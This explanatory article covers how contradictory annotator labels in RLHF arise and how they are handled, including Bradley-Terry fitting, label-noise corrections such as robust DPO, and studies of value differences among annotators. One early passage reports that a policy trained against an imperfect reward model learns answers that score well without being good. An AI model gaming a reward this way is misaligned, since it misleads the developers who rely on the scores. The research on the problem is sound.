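# Annotator disagreement and inconsistency as a source of contradictory reward signals in RLHF

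## How annotators' comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as how clear an explanation is or how good a poem is.

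The annotators who make the comparisons (also called raters or labelers) are mostly paid contractors. They often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier choices, so a model that learns from all of them is learning from partly contradictory instructions. How much this matters depends on where the contradictions come from and how each stage of training handles them.

### From comparisons to a score

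RLHF starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. On its own, this model makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output begins with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

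*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) laid out the steps that became standard. A team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison gives a preference label, a record of which answer one annotator found better. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. Researchers call the language model the policy at this stage, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it could give to a prompt. OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT.

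For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick one of two candidate answers at every turn. The crowdworkers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the training data didn't distinguish a fairly mild preference from an emphatic one. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone still reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

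To get from such labels to scores, most projects use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one. The wider the gap between the scores, the more likely the annotator is to choose the higher-scoring response. Training searches for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula.

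Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 70 prefer A. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the reward gap. The log-probability of the labels is $70 \ln \sigma(\Delta) + 30 \ln(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, which peaks where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$. The fitted gap is therefore $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With 90 votes for A it would be 2.2, and with 50 it would be zero. If all 100 had chosen A, there would be no finite answer, because a wider gap would always fit slightly better. The 30 votes for B keep the gap at 0.85, but we can't tell from the gap who cast them or whether the same 100 people would split the same way next week.

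Only the gap between scores has any meaning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

Real projects seldom have a hundred labels for one pair. In Anthropic's conversations, each pair had only one label, from the worker who was chatting. The reward model is a neural network that generalises across similar pairs, so the contradictions are mostly between labels on different but similar pairs. The fitted gaps can still give good probabilities. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out comparisons, the predictions of the model trained only on helpfulness data were correct at very nearly the rates the formula implies. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

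Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two assumptions behind the formula that people break. The first is that preferences are never circular, but someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality stands out in each comparison. The second is that one reward function underlies all the labels, even though annotators differ.

### Training against the score

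Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy trained only to maximise its score will find answers that score well without being good once it moves far enough from its starting point. Bai and colleagues observed this when they trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores stayed close up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training was higher than the score from the independent one.

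Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ whose answers $y$ to the prompts $x$ earn the highest average reward after subtracting beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is than it was under the reference model, and it is zero if nothing has changed. At a beta of 0.1, doubling an answer's probability subtracts $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.07 points, from its reward, which is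 small compared with the gap of 0.85 that a 70–30 split produces. A small beta therefore lets the reward outweigh the penalty, and raising beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preference labels to adjust the policy's answer probabilities, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so contradictory labels still enter training.

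### How much annotators agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

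Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they know of a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0, because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. *SpecEval* (2025), in which people judged whether model answers complied with written rules, also reports low kappas because most of the answers did comply. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because, with two options in random order, chance agreement is close to one half. Kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement minus one.

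Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cited 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier text summarisation project. They considered such rates "quite high", though the conversion above gives a kappa of around 0.5.

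Anthropic's figure was lower, about 63%, and Bai and colleagues called it poor. It measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on some 320 comparisons, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The team had chosen not to filter crowdworkers by agreement and instead checked the quality of the workers' writing. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the looser control.

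Agreement rates from 2026 fall in much the same range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, with raw agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.428. They were unanimous on only 57.8% of pairs; a majority vote set the label on the rest, and the dissenting votes were left out of the training data. Kappa ranged from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation. The comparisons were deliberately hard, because the team had already removed the weaker reports. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) used an explicit scoring guide, and a blind second check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs found agreement of around 80%. Because the tasks differ, these rates are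 weak evidence of a trend over time, but the kind of question seems to matter more than the year.

An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. If every pair split annotators 84 to 16, two annotators chosen at random would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The first pattern looks like occasional error, while the second looks like division over particular questions.

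Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may judge as the designers would, provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or have their own say as representatives of the public. Agreement is a sensible test for annotators who imitate the designers or report facts, because they have one standard to converge on. There is no reason to expect high agreement from a sample of the public, and Coyne considers the measure inappropriate there.

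### Three sources of contradiction

Contradictory labels can come from differences in annotators' backgrounds, conflicting ideas of what makes a good answer, or one person's inconsistency. A single label is not enough to identify the cause.

Annotators' backgrounds matter because people with different nationalities, politics or professions may want different answers to the same prompt, however carefully they judge. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as following the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. To test how well the learned reward generalized from some contractors to others, they split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose labels they had used in training. The drop is small, but all the contractors had passed the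 same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

Two people with the same background can still judge by different criteria, with one rewarding brevity and the other thoroughness. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict so strongly that reward models the team trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone, 66.5% when they judged safety alone, and 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The overall preference required them to weigh helpfulness against safety, so some of their disagreement lay in how they did this.

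The remaining source is inconsistency within individual annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, with their first choices hidden. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because so few people took part, and a switch to "about the same" would also count as inconsistent.

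Annotators who agree only 68% of the time may still have the same preferences. If two people with identical preferences each pick the wrong answer by accident one time in five, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and each will agree with their own earlier labels just as often. Distinguishing such errors from differences in values requires repeat judgements from the same annotators, which few projects collect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference at all, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion.

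### Human labels in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert describes two other methods alongside it. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the InstructGPT sequence was the whole post-training recipe in 2022, and DeepSeek R1 made verifiable rewards central in 2025. By 2026, several developers were training a set of specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and merging them into one. Developers still use preference labels where there is no right answer to check.

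Many of those labels no longer come from people. Developers often have a language model judge the answers, which costs a fraction as much, and teams new to the field frequently skip human data altogether. Human labels still have the advantage of low bias, though they are noisy, according to the chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book. Model-written examples have largely replaced human ones for instruction tuning, but in his course slides Lambert calls the picture for preference data mixed. AI preference labels do about as well as human ones in academic tests but have not replaced them everywhere. Human comparisons also sell well for evaluating finished models. Arena, whose public site lets visitors choose between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such evaluations to businesses.

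Lambert writes that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore have to use research datasets and the 2022 papers to estimate how contradictory the labels are.

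## The view that disagreement is noise and averages out

The simplest explanation for contradictory labels is that many of them are mistakes. On this view, one answer really is better by a standard that annotators share, but they sometimes misjudge it because they skim, get tired or misread the prompt. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling as two stages: a person forms a judgement in line with the Bradley-Terry model, and then an external factor, such as a distraction, sometimes reverses the label. If the reversals are unrelated to the answers, errors in opposite directions cancel and enough labels will recover the right ranking.

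Some disagreement does look like noise. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from an OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The project's researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. People with deeply different values would be unlikely to converge so easily, although these were colleagues and some may have given way.

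### What random flips do to a score

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would pick A if nobody slipped, and that accidents reverse each label with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. A vote for A then comes either from someone who prefers A and doesn't slip, or from someone who prefers B and does:

$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The fitted score gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, but A still scores higher.

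The same formula can be written as $\tilde{p} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips pull every share towards one half by the same factor, here 0.6, so for a single pair the better answer stays ahead at any flip rate below one half. The score gaps, however, shrink unevenly:

| True share for A | True gap | Observed share at e = 0.2 | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
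| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

At this flip rate no observed gap can exceed 1.39, because even a unanimous preference shows up as an 80–20 split. Random noise therefore preserves the order of two answers much better than the size of the gap between them.

It also makes labels less informative. In the worked example, A's lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 18. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure which response is ahead. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

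### Voting, filtering and smoothing

One remedy is to ask several annotators and keep the majority's choice. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If annotators had all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, extra votes would not have raised agreement, so the gain is evidence against that extreme division, though not against milder ones.

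Measuring the strength of a preference by voting takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when the share of annotators who prefer one response is between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required. Developers can use fewer labels if they drop contested pairs instead. When each pair has only one label, they can train a first reward model and drop the pairs whose two responses it scores nearly equally.

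Label smoothing keeps every pair but treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. If $w$ is the recorded winner and $l$ the recorded loser, the loss that training minimises becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log P(w \succ l) - \alpha \log P(l \succ w)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a pair whose labels all favour one answer has a best-fitting gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, instead of an infinite one. This protects against overconfidence but doesn't undo the shrinkage that flips cause. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ makes the observed share of 0.68 act like 0.61, so the gap shrinks further, from 0.75 to 0.44.

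### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss so that the shrinkage disappears on average. Write $L(w \succ l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a label as recorded, and $L(l \succ w)$ for the loss if the label had been the other way round. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w \succ l) - e\,L(l \succ w)}{1-2e}$$

This method subtracts a little of the opposite label, whereas label smoothing adds a little. To see why subtracting works, suppose the correct label is that A beats B.

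1. With probability $1-e$ the dataset contains the correct label, and the loss is $[(1-e)L(A \succ B) - e\,L(B \succ A)]/(1-2e)$.
2. With probability $e$ it contains the reversed label, and the loss is $[(1-e)L(B \succ A) - e\,L(A \succ B)]/(1-2e)$.
3. Weight each loss by its probability and add them. The $L(B \succ A)$ terms cancel, since one is $-e(1-e)$ and the other $+e(1-e)$.
4. The $L(A \succ B)$ terms add up to $(1-e)^2 - e^2$, which equals $1-2e$. Dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $L(A \succ B)$, the loss on a clean label.

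In the worked example, each recorded label has a weight of 4/3 and its opposite has a weight of −1/3. A's effective share is then 4/3 × 0.68 − 1/3 × 0.32 = 0.80, which restores the original gap of 1.39.

The correction increases every label's effect on training, including that of the wrong labels, and it is right only on average. Under simplifying assumptions about the policy and the coverage of the data, Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as training on clean labels, the same factor as in the counting argument above. The correction also requires a value for the flip rate, which they suggest tuning on held-out data.

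Robust DPO was tested on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, learned to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. The training data were 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, and 40% of the labels were flipped. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing, and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as DPO on clean labels. In standard RLHF, a similar correction to the reward model raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94, short of the 0.99 reached on clean data.

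This test favoured the method, since the errors were exactly the kind it corrects. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where nobody knows the true flip rate, setting the assumed rate to 0.1 worked best. At that setting, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, ordinary DPO by 46% and smoothing by 39%. The policy was Llama 2 7B and the judge was GPT-4. Yet a 10% flip rate can't explain much of the disagreement in that dataset. Two annotators with the same clear preferences and a 10% error rate would agree 82% of the time, but Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time. The rest of the disagreement must come from close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, or from something other than random slips.

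### Experiments that add errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much label errors harm the trained policy in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated labels from it with error rates of 5% to 50%, and trained a much smaller model on those labels with DPO. The tasks were summarisation and dialogue. At error rates below 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, training still did more good than harm.

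Reward models show a similar tolerance when researchers measure only their accuracy at picking the right answer. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave only about 55%, and guessing gets half the answers right. The estimated preference probabilities drifted towards 0.5 without reversing, as expected from the algebra.

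*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, about half of which will be correct by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% with half the labels replaced, and to 53.2% with all of them replaced. The damage varied by type of question. With three quarters of the labels random, the model still got 74% of the safety questions right but only 55% of the hard chat questions.

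Label noise can damage a reward model while barely lowering its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one point. However, the average gap between the scores of paired answers halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. A simple formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for nearly tied pairs and at lower rates for clear ones, so the larger model held up better than predicted. Scores also became more dependent on length. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu flipped 30% of the labels.

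To test whether this affected the answers people would get, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. The improvement from this selection, as scored by the undamaged model, shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. The damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

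These studies differ on whether the pattern of errors matters. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as uniform ones at the same overall rate. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The designs explain at least part of the difference. Gao and colleagues made the labels on close pairs nearly random, whereas Wu reversed all of them, so the overall error rate was 30% but the rate within that group was 100%, well past the point at which errors cancel.

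### Choosing which pairs to train on

If contested labels are mostly noise, removing them should help. Lin and colleagues start from the problem that, with one vote per pair, a 55–45 preference looks the same as a 99–1 preference. Let $p$ be the probability that the recorded winner would win a fresh vote. They show that the squared error from treating each vote as certain is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2$$

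This factor is small when preferences are strong and similar in strength. But the full expression multiplies it by the average squared score gap, which grows as pairs become clearer. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish that clear pairs are better, and the claim depends on the experiments.

For those, they trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the pairs by the gap between its scores for the two answers, and trained new reward models on the top-ranked share. They then used each reward model for RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with the ones annotators chose. The table gives the best win rate for each policy across several cut-offs.

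| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Picking the best cut-off makes the filtered results look somewhat better than they are, but filtering beat random selection at nearly every cut-off. The reward models' plain accuracy hardly changed, but the confidence of their predictions improved. Results got worse when the filter removed too much, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

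Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, went further and reversed suspect labels. They scored the same dataset with ten reward models and ranked pairs by how strongly the models supported the recorded winner. A reward model trained only on the bottom tenth, or only on the next tenth, did worse than chance, and reversing those labels brought performance up to normal. Some of the labels were plain mistakes. In one pair, about how to study efficiently for a test, "That's a tough one" was marked better than a paragraph of sensible advice. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain from reversing the 25% of labels in this dataset that a reward model contradicted.

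A gain of this kind doesn't prove that the reversed labels were errors. A reward model learns what most annotators chose in similar cases, so a label it contradicts may come from a mistake or from a minority with different priorities. Wang and colleagues' results are some evidence for the second explanation. In 100 comparisons on harmful prompts, the policy trained with reversed labels beat ordinary RLHF 66 times and lost 10. On requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may be the cause, in which case some of the "noise" was disagreement over what to reward.

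An earlier experiment by Gooding and Mansoor shows why a developer might want to keep some contested pairs. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarisation data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. The high-agreement model's scores correlated best with experts' ratings of factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.74 respectively.

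Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree when one summary is obviously worse, and a reward model learns only superficial lessons from obvious differences. This is compatible with the noise view, because a 60–40 split indicates that two answers are close, which the model can't learn from lopsided votes. The study covered one task and small training sets, but its results fit with Lin and colleagues' finding that filtering can go too far, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on only the clearest tenth of pairs led to overfitting.

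### When errors cancel

All the calculations with a single flip rate assume that errors don't depend on the content of the answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, but B is longer, and one in five of those who prefer A picks B because it looks more thorough. If everyone who prefers B picks B, A's share of the labels is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. B then wins even though most annotators prefer A, and collecting more labels makes this wrong result more certain.

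Xu and colleagues consider independence unrealistic because long or difficult answers are harder to judge. They estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistencies also vary with the subject. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) made flips depend on a feature that did not affect the true preference. These flips did no more harm than random ones when the features were symmetrically distributed, but when the features were skewed, the error of one method designed for noisy labels rose from 0.63 to 0.85 at the highest flip rate.

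The errors must also be centred on a judgement that annotators share. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 20% of annotators have the opposite preferences to the other 80%. If the larger group picks A 80% of the time and the smaller group picks it 20% of the time, A's overall share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the same as with random flips. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.2 would correct the share to 80%, which is the larger group's preference, and remove the smaller group's preference from the reward. Vote shares can't distinguish the two situations, so the argument for averaging depends on other evidence that the dissenting labels are mistakes.

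## The view that annotators want different things

The rival view is that most dissenting labels are sincere. Annotators want different things from an answer, and each judges reasonably well by their own standard, but those standards conflict. If so, collecting more labels would measure the disagreement more precisely but not reduce it.

### How two consistent annotators contradict each other

Suppose Ana and Ben choose between answers by scoring each one in their heads. Both give up to 10 points for accuracy, and they always agree on how many. Ana then takes off a point for every 100 words because she dislikes reading long answers. Ben adds a point for every 100 words because he likes detail.

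| First answer | Second answer | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 8, 50 words | Accuracy 8, 350 words | 7.5 and 4.5 | 8.5 and 11.5 |
| Accuracy 8, 100 words | Accuracy 7, 400 words | 7 and 3 | 9 and 11 |
| Accuracy 9, 100 words | Accuracy 3, 300 words | 8 and 0 | 10 and 6 |

Ana prefers the first answer every time. Ben prefers the second answer in the first two pairs and agrees with Ana only on the last, where the long answer's length doesn't make up for its inaccuracy. Neither makes a mistake, and both would make the same choices next week. Their labels still split one to one on each of the first two pairs, so the fitted score gap is zero, just as it would be if both had guessed and chosen different answers.

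The conflict is harder to spot when each pair has only one label. If Ana labels the first pair and Ben the second, the data contain one win for a short answer and one for a long answer. The labels stop looking contradictory once we know who gave them, but developers rarely give the reward model that information. The annotator's identity is an example of hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input.

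### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether real disagreements look like this, using two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which answer they preferred, if either, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also put back the high-disagreement pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

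Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Agreement was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

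These rates don't rule out noise. If four annotators shared the same clear preference and each made a mistake on 12% of pairs, they would split on about 40% of pairs. The case for real differences therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed. The team read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
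|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
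| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words to go through the factors, while the other took 53 words and said that it depends on the person. Another user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are fair readings of the request. Annotators also disagreed about refusals. When someone asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said that there are none and the other began to list some.

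Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. With only 50 to 100 examples, a figure of 24% could easily be off by eight to twelve points. Three of the researchers also independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, so even the experts often differed over why annotators had disagreed.

The errors in the last row are mistakes in the model's answers. Annotators disagree over them when one person misses a mistake, which is noise, or when both notice it but disagree about how much it matters, which is not noise. The taxonomy has no category for an annotator who skims or clicks the wrong button. If an annotator did so on a pair with one long and one short answer, the coders might well have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

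Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement, since factors such as verbosity, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced over 75% of it. This is good evidence against treating all dissent as error, as ordinary reward modeling does. But it shows only that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, not how often that explanation was the true one.

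### Disagreements that the answers never raise

Style may dominate the table partly because the candidate answers differed mainly in style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three of the four answers were written to differ in values, for example one secular, one traditional and one balanced.

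The survey measured people on two dimensions from research on how values vary around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of these values.

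Language models varied much less. The team had 21 models answer the same prompts, and the English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to a prompt by the usual random sampling, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

Preference labels can record a difference in values only if the candidate replies differ in a way that reflects it. If someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, annotators may appear to agree. Ordinary datasets therefore probably understate how much people's values differ. We can't estimate by how much from the survey, because the researchers designed its answers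 to bring out such differences, which may matter less in most real conversations.

### Country, age, gender and ethnicity

If annotators disagree because they want different things, some of the disagreement should correlate with their backgrounds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Of these, 1,396 then conversed with 21 language models on topics they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

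Participants mostly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 on a scale from 0 to 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were far more divided on whether a model should be aligned with their values, where the average rating was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

Participants' favourite models also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the United States than it did overall. Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These shifts overstate the effect of region, because people in different places asked about different things and any random sample of 100 participants also changed the order of the top ten. Comparing people who asked the same question is a better test. Fourteen people, seven religious and seven not, asked whether God exists, and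 their ratings still differed from person to person.

No single model suited most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when its answer was among those shown. When 100 White participants chose one model for everyone in simulations, average satisfaction across the US sample was at least as high as when a representative group chose, but non-White participants were worse off.

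Age made the most difference to model rankings in a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of two or three places can reflect a very small difference in preference.

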